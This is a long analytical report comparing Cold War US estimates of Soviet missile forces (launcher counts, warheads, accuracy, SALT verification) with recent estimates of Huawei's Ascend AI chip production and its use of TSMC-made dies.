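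Two other pieces of evidence arrived before the satellites had photographed much Soviet territory. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Analysts gradually worked out what had happened, partly from an unusual number of flights into the area. Test launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a second ICBM, the SS-7, so they might have decided not to deploy many of the first.

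Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began meeting American and British officers in April 1961. He told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet Union could not fire even one or two ICBMs. He was exaggerating, since the Soviets had four working launchers, but his claim was much closer to the truth than any American forecast. Three weeks after the CIA circulated his report, the majority still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. Parkinson and Potter write that his word alone was not enough to close the gap. The agencies were probably reasonable not to rely on it, because he was one source and they had no count to compare with his claim.

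In that June 1961 estimate, the agencies gave two possible reasons for the lack of confirmed sites. Either the Soviets had hidden them in areas that American cameras had not covered well, or they had built very few. Over the summer, satellite pictures made the first explanation much harder to believe. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and had identified five confirmed or possible complexes. The pictures also showed that many suspected sites were either unrelated to ICBMs or barely begun.

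On September 21, 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and said the number would not rise much in the next few months. The new estimate was still about three to six times too high. The Air Force dissented again because it expected the Soviets to deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap and then build up faster than the other agencies thought.

### The underestimates of the 1960s

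Penkovsky had also warned that the situation would be different in two or three years. The Soviets had 91 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and then built far faster than American officials expected. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly that the Soviets had given up trying to match the American missile force. By 1972, when the SALT I agreement froze both sides' launchers, the Soviets had about 1,600 ICBM launchers finished or under construction, against 1,054 for the United States.

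In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), an article in *Foreign Policy*, the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested US forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers. He compared the forecasts that defense secretaries had given in their annual statements to Congress with what the Soviets later deployed. The Soviets deployed more than the midpoint of the forecast range in 49 of 51 cases, and more than the top of the range in 42. Wohlstetter was arguing against a popular theory that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans, built too much in response and so provoked the Soviets to build more.

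Wohlstetter's critics, among them Michael Nacht in *The Delicate Balance of Error* (1975), objected to his choice of evidence. The choice matters because his series begins just after the missile gap and so leaves out the most famous overestimate. It also leaves out missile defenses, which American officials in the same decade expected the Soviets to build in much larger numbers than they did. The errors in the 51 forecasts are also not independent, since officials who fail to foresee one large Soviet buildup will get every forecast for the following years wrong in the same direction.

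These objections weaken Wohlstetter's general claim about American estimates, but they don't explain away the missile forecasts, which were too low year after year while satellite counts of launchers were good. Satellite photographs showed the launchers the Soviets had finished or started, which was enough to forecast a year or two ahead. Beyond that, forecasters had to guess how many more the Soviets would decide to build. They guessed too high in 1960 and too low after 1961.

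## Soviet ICBMs in the 1970s: launchers, warheads and accuracy

By 1972 the United States could count Soviet missile launchers by satellite well enough for the two governments to base a treaty on the count. The SALT I interim agreement, signed that May, froze fixed land-based ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Over the next 12 years the number of modern Soviet launchers rose by about 8%, while the number of warheads on them grew roughly fivefold.

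### Why the treaty counted launchers

Most ICBM launchers were silos, reinforced shafts in the ground. Like earlier launch sites, they were fixed and hard to hide. Neither government would let the other's inspectors in, so each had to check the agreement with "national technical means", its term for satellites and other remote sensors. Both promised not to interfere with these sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

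The agreement's text, reprinted in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), gives no ICBM totals. It bars both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers after July 1, 1972. Negotiators therefore didn't have to agree on how many launchers the Soviets already had, because any new construction would be a violation.

The Americans wanted to ban mobile missiles because they would be difficult to verify, but the Soviets refused and the agreement left them out. The negotiators also tried to limit the size of missiles by limiting the size of silos. Neither side could convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, or increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15%. A silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has about 52% more room, so this limit was looser than it sounds. The Soviets also would not agree on what a "heavy" missile was, so the United States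 announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviets.

### Several warheads on one missile

In the 1970s both countries fitted their missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small final stage, which steers itself and releases them one at a time toward different targets. A satellite photograph of a closed silo can't show how many warheads are inside. SALT I did not limit warheads, so both sides were free to add them, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out.

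The United States did this first, and by the mid-1970s it had about 2,200 warheads on its ICBMs. The Soviets deployed their first MIRVs in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year. These figures come from Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, who also used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry, to reconstruct the Soviet force year by year. Adding up his figures gives these totals:

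| Soviet ICBM force | 1972 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern launchers | 1,293 | 1,398 |
| Warheads | 1,293 | about 6,450 |
| Separate targets they could attack | 1,293 | about 6,000 |

The launcher totals leave out the oldest Soviet ICBMs, which is one reason the 1972 figure is lower than 1,618. The last two rows differ in 1984 because 220 older missiles each carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately. Another 100 launchers held missiles with no warheads.

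American intelligence agencies could count Soviet launchers well but had trouble forecasting the number of warheads. In 1974 they expected the Soviets to have between 7,000 and 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Their forecasts in the later 1970s ranged from 6,500 to 9,000, but in 1981 and 1982 they predicted about 10,000 by 1988. According to Podvig, the Soviets had planned since around 1970 to reach 6,200 to 6,500 warheads in the early 1980s and then stop.

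### How much a missile could carry

A missile's payload, or throw-weight, limits how many warheads it can carry and how large they can be. Soviet missiles were generally bigger than American ones. The largest, which American analysts called the SS-18, could carry either one 20-megaton warhead or ten of about half a megaton each. In a launcher count, either version counts as one, the same as a small missile with a single warhead. Counting launchers is therefore cruder than counting H100-equivalents, which at least weight each chip by its arithmetic speed.

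Payload also shows how many warheads a country could add without building more launchers. Podvig found that the Soviets had considered putting as many as 38 warheads on a version of the SS-18 and 18 on a version of the SS-19, which normally carried six. They dropped these plans after the 1979 SALT II treaty banned such increases, though he thinks they may simply have found the designs impractical.

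In the mid-1970s some American analysts began to compare the United States and the Soviet Union by the total payload each would have left after a nuclear first strike. This measure favored the Soviets because they had put more of their force into large land-based missiles. Other experts doubted that it meant much. Comparing ICBMs alone left out much of the American force. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) noted that submarines carried about half of American warheads, and that bombers carried about half of the force's power to destroy large areas.

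### Accuracy and the chance of destroying a silo

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. To estimate the chance that one warhead destroys a silo, they also need its lethal radius (LR), the greatest distance at which its explosion would still destroy that silo. The usual formula is:

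Kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

The formula assumes that the warhead works and that misses scatter around the target in a bell-curve pattern, with half the warheads falling more than one CEP away and one in 16 falling more than two CEPs away.

Suppose a warhead has a lethal radius of 300 meters and a CEP of 300 meters. It has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. Halving the CEP to 150 meters raises the chance to about 94%. Doubling the lethal radius would have the same effect, but it would take about eight times the explosive yield, such as 3.2 megatons instead of 0.4. This is because the energy of the blast spreads through a volume, so the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield.

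A country could therefore make its missiles much more dangerous to enemy silos without building more silos or adding warheads, much as better software and training methods can get more out of the same chips. The danger also depends on how well the target is protected. Leitenberg (2026) points out that a missile that can destroy an unprotected launcher on the surface may no longer be able to destroy the other side's missiles once they are moved into hardened silos.

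Extra warheads could only partly make up for poor accuracy. The first explosion at a silo can destroy later warheads or throw them off course, an effect known as fratricide. The Congressional Budget Office thought this would probably limit an attacker to one or two explosions per target. Many of the 6,000 to 7,000 warheads the Soviets might eventually have would therefore be no use in a single attack on American silos. The office estimated that the Soviets could destroy 40 to 60% of American ICBMs with a CEP of 1,200 to 1,500 feet (about 370 to 460 meters), and over 90% with a CEP of 600 feet (about 180 meters). Even at 600 feet, there would be a 5% chance that the attack destroyed only 75% and left 250 missiles.

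### The dispute over the SS-19

The Soviets began deploying the SS-19 in 1975, and by 1985 they had 360, with 2,160 warheads. Whether these warheads could destroy American silos depended mostly on their accuracy, which satellites could not photograph. American agencies estimated it from observations of Soviet test flights. The agencies generally worked from the same data but interpreted it differently, according to *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (The New York Times, 1985).

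| Source and date | Missile | CEP in meters |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, 1974 | first Soviet missiles with MIRVs | 470 at best |
| US agencies, after 1976 | the same | about 400 |
| US agencies, late 1970s | improved versions | 220–280 |
| CIA, 1985 | SS-19 | about 400 |
| Soviet records | first SS-19 | 650 |
| Soviet records | improved SS-19 | 350–430 |

The estimate of 400 meters followed a challenge from Team B, a panel of outside experts set up in 1976 to question the CIA's conclusions. In October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts had not expected the next generation of missiles until the early 1980s, and they apparently decided it had arrived early. They gave the improved missiles roughly the accuracy they had forecast for that generation, or better. The Soviets had improved the guidance, but by much less than the analysts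 assumed.

The 1977 estimates helped persuade many American officials that there would be a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. They also helped to justify the MX, a new and more accurate American ICBM. Gordon reported in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* that the estimates influenced the arms talks too. The Carter administration had wanted to limit the SS-18 in particular, but it became more willing to accept an overall limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads once the SS-19 looked just as dangerous.

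In July 1985, Gordon broke the news that the CIA had raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP by "better than a third", to about 400 meters. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) disagreed in a footnote. Published accounts differ on the size of the revision. Gordon's figures imply that the old estimate was about 300 meters, while Podvig cites a change from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles, or from about 220 to 390 meters.

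With a lethal radius of 300 meters, a round number used for illustration, a missile with a CEP of 220 meters has a 72% chance of destroying a silo, and one with a CEP of 400 meters has a 32% chance. If the Soviets fired two reliable warheads at each of 1,000 silos, about 75 silos would survive in the first case and about 460 in the second, even though the number of Soviet missiles and warheads is the same in both.

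The argument about American vulnerability continued after the revision. Officials told The New York Times that the Soviets still had about 3,000 warheads on their SS-18s, or three for every Minuteman silo. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985) is probably the estimate that Gordon was describing. It put the chance that two SS-18 warheads would destroy a silo at 70% in one view and 80 to 85% in another.

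Podvig thinks the agencies overrated the SS-18 as well. In the Soviet records, its improved version had a CEP of about 370 meters. US intelligence had credited the Soviets with an ability to destroy American silos that, by his calculation, they didn't reach until ten years later, in 1991, and then only barely. He relies heavily on one official's papers and on a simple model of an attack. The test flights he cites covered only about 6,300 kilometers, compared with 8,000 to 9,000 in a real attack. But missiles are usually less accurate over longer distances, so correcting for this would probably strengthen his case.

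The same records suggest that American analysts overestimated how well Soviet silos could withstand an attack. Podvig cites American estimates of at least 5,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, but the strongest Soviet silos were built to withstand 1,500, and about 40% of all Soviet silos were built for 150 or less. Both mistakes, neither of which was a counting error, made the Soviet force look stronger than it was.

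### The Backfire bomber's range

American agencies had a similar argument about the range of the Backfire, a swing-wing bomber that a US satellite first photographed in August 1969. If it could reach the United States and return without refueling, it arguably belonged in the treaty's total of strategic weapons. Otherwise, it was a medium-range bomber for use against Europe and American ships.

Analysts estimated the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber by measuring it in photographs, working out how much fuel might fit inside, and making assumptions about its engines and how it would fly. In 1976 the CIA and the State Department put the range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles, while the Air Force put it at 5,400. The true figure was about 3,700, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*.

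Satellites provided evidence of how the Soviets intended to use the Backfire bomber. The Soviets had based it for regional and naval missions and were not building the tanker fleet that regular attacks on the United States would have required. In SALT II, the two sides agreed not to count it as an intercontinental bomber as long as the Soviets did not equip it for refueling in flight. Its status therefore depended partly on whether it had a refueling probe, which was much easier to verify than its range.

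### Counting rules for warheads

In November 1974, American and Soviet leaders agreed on the outline of SALT II. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, and up to 1,320 systems with MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. To apply the second limit, each side needed to know which of the other's silos held missiles with MIRVs, but it still could not look inside them.

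They solved this by counting launchers by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever was in it. SALT II also capped the warheads on each existing type at the largest number the country had already tested on it, which was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. Both sides could multiply these limits by the number of launchers of each type to get a warhead total based on what they had observed.

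Such a total could be too high or too low. The Soviets had 308 SS-18 launchers, which count as 3,080 warheads under this method. By Podvig's figures, 30 of those missiles carried a single large warhead, so the real number was about 2,810. In their 1985 estimate, American agencies judged that the Soviets had put more warheads on some missiles than they had ever tested. If so, the method could seriously undercount.

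The United States never ratified SALT II, although both countries largely kept to its limits for several years. The START treaty of 1991 again assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and it also limited total payload. None of these treaties limited accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office had suggested limiting it indirectly by restricting flight tests, since engineers need them to improve a missile's guidance and the other side can observe them.

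### The case for counting launchers

Launcher counts were easier to verify than the measures that strategists cared about more. Anyone with good satellite pictures could count silos, and a country that wanted to cheat on a large scale would have had to hide hundreds of construction sites. American agencies argued for years about the SS-19's CEP, and an agreement based on it would have led to the same dispute.

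Counting launchers also put a real limit on the Soviet force. Russian Life (2007) reports that the Soviets were adding about 200 ICBMs a year during the SALT I negotiations. In Podvig's figures, the modern force reached 1,416 launchers in 1976 and was still at 1,398 in 1990. Without a limit on launchers, the caps on warheads per missile would have had little effect, because the Soviets could have built more missiles.

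The treaties may not have caused the Soviets to stop. Podvig argues that costs and competition among missile designers set the size of the program, and that arms control may have mattered less. The limit on launchers gave both countries a reason to put more warheads on each missile, and both did.

Launchers became harder to count once the Soviets put missiles on trucks and trains. They began deploying the truck-mounted SS-25 in 1985, and by 1990, 321 of their 1,398 ICBM launchers were mobile.

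## Taking apart Huawei's AI chips: the discovery of dies made by TSMC

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyzes chips by taking them apart, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. US export rules bar TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, from supplying Huawei, and the company says it stopped doing so in September 2020. Huawei obtained between 2 and 3 million TSMC dies, according to published estimates. Anyone who assumed that Chinese factories had made them could have counted Huawei's chips correctly and still badly misjudged how many more China could make.

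### The Sophgo order

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. TSMC must comply with it because its factories in Taiwan use American equipment. Without a US license, TSMC was not allowed to make chips for Huawei, or certain advanced chips for any customer in China, according to a Reuters article in Claims Journal (2025).

In October 2024 TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company. TSMC later described the episode in its annual report (Taipei Times, 2025). The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo had ordered a chip that matched the die in the 910B, and TSMC stopped shipping to it.

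Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. The match is strong evidence that the die came from Sophgo's order, since a contract chipmaker works from the customer's design and can compare it with the die. It is weaker evidence about what happened next, and there is no public account of how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei or of what Sophgo knew. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* refers to "shell companies" in the plural, so there may have been other intermediaries.

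In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of the 7-nanometer generation or newer that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same blacklist as Huawei and announced the Foundry Rule, which in effect limits advanced chip production to designers on an approved list. Lennart Heim of RAND told Reuters that TSMC should have refused Sophgo's order because the design was for AI and the customer was Chinese.

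As of November 2026, the Commerce Department does not seem to have announced a penalty or formal charges against TSMC. Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters in April 2025 that the company might pay $1 billion or more to settle it. TSMC said it was cooperating. The department has settled other cases, including one with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million over equipment that its Korean subsidiary had sent to a restricted Chinese company, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

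Washington has continued to tighten the rules for chipmakers. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported that two senators asked the administration in June 2026 to stop companies like TSMC from making AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. A broader rule, which took effect on November 19, requires chipmakers to presume that a logic chip made with 16-nanometer or newer technology is a restricted AI chip if it has enough transistors, unless an approved designer certifies otherwise. Chinese designers can no longer rebut this presumption without US approval, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). UDN's *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車* summarized a Reuters report in which sources said TSMC then told affected Chinese customers to suspend such orders until they had a US license.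 TSMC said only that it would follow the law.

### How a teardown identifies the factory

Technicians usually X-ray the sealed package to see how the parts are arranged. They then remove the lid, use heat, acid or grinding to free the dies, and photograph each one under a microscope.

Many dies carry tiny markings in their metal layers, such as a company name, a part number or a year. The designer decides what to print, so the markings are a good clue to who designed the chip but a poorer one to who manufactured it. A company that wants to hide a die's origin can omit the markings or make them misleading.

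The dimensions of the circuit are much harder to disguise. Technicians cut through the die and examine the exposed edge with an electron microscope. They measure the distance, or pitch, between neighboring transistors and between neighboring wires, and count the layers of metal. They also grind the die down layer by layer to see how the designers laid out its basic circuits. Each chipmaker has its own rules for these dimensions and usually supplies its own library of standard circuit blocks, so chips of the same generation from different makers have different patterns. Technicians compare the results with those from chips whose maker is known.

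A comparison of two phone processors shows why one measurement is not enough. SMIC made Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, and TSMC made MediaTek's Helio G99. The wiring figures come from a new SemiAnalysis laboratory, as Notebookcheck reported, and the densities are SemiAnalysis' estimates for the two manufacturing processes.

| Measurement | SMIC (N+3 process) | TSMC (N6 process) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest wiring pitch | 32.5 nanometers | about 40 nanometers |
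| Transistors per square millimeter | about 113 million | about 108 million |

The densities differ by only about 5%, which could easily be measurement error, but the wiring pitches differ by almost a fifth. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) explain in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC reaches this density with an older kind of lithography, printing the finest patterns in several passes.

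Marketing names are little help in identifying the process used to make a chip. Before TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030, observers had guessed that SMIC was using a 5-nanometer process, a 6-nanometer one or an improved version of its existing 7-nanometer one. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies it as a further development of the 7-nanometer process, based on the chip's structure and dimensions.

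TechInsights sells its detailed results to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check how it identified the die in the 910B. TSMC's reaction corroborates the finding better than a second laboratory could, because TSMC had the original design and reported a possible diversion to two governments despite having strong reasons to deny the finding.

### What a few samples can prove

A good teardown can show who made the dies in one particular chip, but not how many others like it exist. It is also a poor guide to when the factory made the dies, because a date code on the package usually gives the date of assembly, and a die may have spent a year or more in storage before that.

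The remedy is to open more chips. Suppose SMIC made a share *s* of the dies in all Ascends, and laboratories pick *n* chips at random, each with dies from a single maker. The chance that all *n* contain TSMC dies is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The table shows how large SMIC's share could be before that chance falls below 5%.

| Chips opened, all with TSMC dies | Largest SMIC share still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
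| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Even if 20 sampled chips all contained TSMC dies, as many as one in seven of Huawei's chips could still contain Chinese-made ones. The samples are also not random, because laboratories test whatever chips they can buy, and several chips from one dealer may come from the same batch. Huawei may also have used its TSMC dies first, so chips from an early year would be poor evidence about later ones.

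In August, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, which combines two of the 910B's logic dies in one package. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights said in October that several samples contained TSMC dies and an older type of high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

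In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis article from that April, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) had made the stronger claim that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained used TSMC dies. They did not say how many chips that was. If it was fewer than ten, SMIC could still have made a quarter or more of Huawei's dies.

TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910Cs it opened, which refutes the account in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That article had argued that CSIS confused two designs, and that TSMC made dies only for the original Ascend 910 of 2019, while SMIC made those for the 910B and 910C. SMIC did make some Ascend dies, however, so another sample could still contain one.

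The memory is harder to interpret than the logic dies, since a teardown can identify the company that made a part but not the people who traded it. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. That could be true, because other Chinese companies could still buy high-bandwidth memory until the end of 2024, and SemiAnalysis believes that some of Samsung's Chinese customers passed it on to Huawei.

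### From samples to millions of dies

None of the stockpile estimates comes from teardowns. Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS added "if true" before drawing conclusions. The officials may have been passing on TSMC's own number, since TSMC must know how many dies it shipped to Sophgo and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. That would make the figure quite reliable, but CSIS does not explain where the officials got it.

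A month later, Heim gave Reuters a higher figure, saying that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably ended up with Huawei. Eight days after that, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. Heim and SemiAnalysis may have used the same source, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. IFP's *The H20 Problem* gives a total of over 3 million, but that includes dies for Chinese AI companies other than Huawei.

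Strictly speaking, the estimates do not conflict, because 2.9 million is more than 2 million. The sources may also have counted different things. If TSMC sold 2.9 million dies on uncut wafers and about 70% of them worked, Huawei would have had about 2 million usable dies. No source says this happened, and SemiAnalysis treats all 2.9 million as usable.

More dies are lost when workers assemble them into packages. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived this step. The table shows how many 910Cs Huawei could build if it used every die for them.

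| | From 2 million dies | From 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| Every package works | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| 75% of packages work | 750,000 | about 1.09 million |

The highest result is nearly twice the lowest, although both start from the same discovery.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers through Sophgo, but that amount is consistent with both SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.9 million dies and the 2 million that officials described. CSIS gives the area of the die as 665.61 square millimeters, so about 80 whole dies fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer, allowing for the space wasted at the curved edge. At an assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. The result is 2.9 million if 72% of the dies work and 2 million if half of them do.

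The $500 million figure may not be independent evidence. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million of sales. SemiAnalysis published its figure eight days after Reuters reported the possible fine, and said that $1 billion was twice what TSMC had made from the wafers. It may have had sales data, or it may have halved the fine. It also wrote that TSMC "is being fined" $1 billion, although Reuters had reported only that a fine was possible.

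Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* likewise suggested that the size of the fine gave away the volume of chips. This works only if regulators plan to impose the maximum, and they often settle for much less:

- Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, or about 27% of their value.
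- Bosch, a German engineering company, agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over about $72 million of goods shipped to Huawei or its affiliates, or about half their value, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls.

At the Bosch rate, a $1 billion fine would imply $2 billion of sales. That would be about $690 for each of the 2.9 million dies, or more than $40,000 a wafer, which is hard to believe. So either the government was considering a fine near the maximum, or the people who spoke to Reuters were describing the most that TSMC could owe.

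### What the foreign dies did to the forecast

The discovery changed what analysts could infer about future production, but it gave them no reason to lower their count of the Ascend chips China already had. An AI chip in a Chinese data center does the same work whether its die was made in Taiwan or Shanghai.

Suppose a country adds 800,000 chips in a year, and 600,000 of them contain foreign dies from a stockpile. If the stockpile then runs out and the country's own factories don't expand, it will add only 200,000 the next year. An analyst who knew only the total would have expected another 800,000. The US Army's 1957 projection of Bison numbers started from the rate at which a factory was building aircraft. A similar projection from Ascend deliveries would have depended partly on how fast Huawei was using up its stockpile of TSMC dies.

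In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the stock a "die bank". They thought Huawei would have made far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025 without it, and in September 2025 they expected it to run out within nine months.

They count about 1.3 million Ascends shipped in those two years, which would have needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million logic dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging, Huawei would have needed 2.4 to 2.8 million. TSMC's dies alone would have been enough if Huawei had 2.9 million of them, but if it had only 2 million, it would have needed another 400,000 to 800,000 from SMIC.

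SMIC could have made many dies even if the higher figure is right. SemiAnalysis includes SMIC dies in its totals, and Huawei may have stored some of them for later. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace the Taiwanese supply by the end of 2025, and forecast that output would fall in 2026 because of a shortage of memory. If SemiAnalysis is right, using up the die bank would matter much less than one might expect from the total of 2.9 million. Someone who thought SMIC less capable would expect a sharp fall in output even if Huawei had plenty of memory.

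John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the TSMC dies a "catastrophic failure of export control policy", according to Evertiq. He was right that the controls on TSMC had failed, but if Huawei needed a foreign supplier for its best AI chip, that is also some evidence that the separate controls on chipmaking equipment were holding SMIC back.

### Who makes the Ascend 950

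Huawei cannot have used the old TSMC dies in the Ascend 950PR, which it launched in March 2026. According to Epoch AI, the 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each, while the 910C has two of about 665. The new dies must therefore date from after the Sophgo order. Epoch expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC and thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve the yield. About 140 of the new dies fit on a wafer, compared with about 80 of the old ones.

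This is a reasonable inference from the design, but no public teardown appears to have identified who made the 950's dies. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, measured the speed of the 950PR's processor and memory, but such tests don't show where a chip came from. Huawei describes the memory as its own, though Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) notes that the supplier is unknown.

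The Kirin 9030 is the best evidence so far that SMIC could make the 950, because it shows that SMIC can make enough chips with its newest process to sell them in phones. But a phone processor is much smaller than an AI chip's logic die, so a process that makes phone chips profitably may still leave most of the larger dies on each wafer unusable.

Huawei may also have found another way to get chips from TSMC. In 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips and data center processors. It had also heard, but could not verify, a rumor that another intermediary was supplying wafers. If a laboratory found a TSMC die in a 950, the die could not have come from the old stockpile, and the Commerce Department would have a new breach to investigate.

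## How many AI chips Huawei makes: wafers, yield and memory

Estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to just over 800,000, and the evidence now favors the top of that range. Some estimates came from people who knew Huawei's plans, and analysts calculated others from the capacity of Chinese chip factories or the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Those factories could probably make enough logic dies for well over a million chips a year, so memory supply has become the better basis for estimating Huawei's output.

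### The competing figures

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. In June 2025, Kessler, the Commerce Department's export-control chief, gave a figure of 200,000 for 2025. In September, people familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg separate figures for chips and dies, which appear in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

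The higher figures come from SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and IDC, a market research firm that counts shipments. Dir.bg's *Nvidia губи Китай* gives IDC's number for 2025, and Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives the one for early 2026.

| Year | Source | Published | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | 200,000 | 910Bs |
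| 2024 | Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | September 2025 | 507,000 | all Ascends, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | Kessler | June 2025 | at most 200,000 | finished chips |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | September 2025 | about 300,000 | 910Cs |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | September 2025 | up to 1 million | dies |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | all Ascends |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | all Ascends |
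| 2025 | IDC | 2026 | 812,000 | chips shipped |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | September 2025 | 600,000 | 910Cs |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | September 2025 | up to 1.6 million | dies |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | all Ascends |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | October 2026 | 572,000 | chips shipped |

Converting the estimates to the same units removes some of the disagreement. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip in 2026, which together would use exactly 1.6 million dies. For 2025, 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of the million dies. If Huawei put the other 400,000 into 910Bs, it would have made 700,000 chips, only 13% fewer than SemiAnalysis estimated. But Bloomberg's die counts include dies that Huawei already had in storage, so they don't measure how many dies factories made that year.

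The Center for European Policy Analysis reported Kessler's figure as a limit on what Huawei could make, while CFR describes it as a Commerce Department forecast for all of China. Either way, Kessler may not have counted chips built from TSMC dies.

In December 2025, CFR called 800,000 chips twice the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had already published an estimate of 805,000. According to CFR, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. That range is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, so CFR may have confused the two years.

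IDC's 812,000 is within 1% of SemiAnalysis' figure, but the press accounts don't explain how IDC counts, and the two firms may talk to some of the same suppliers. Huawei's revenue offers a separate check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts the company's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion, or about $9,300 per chip for 805,000 chips. That is well below the roughly $16,000 that Blablová and Rahman give as the price of a 910B. At that price, the revenue would cover only about 470,000 chips.

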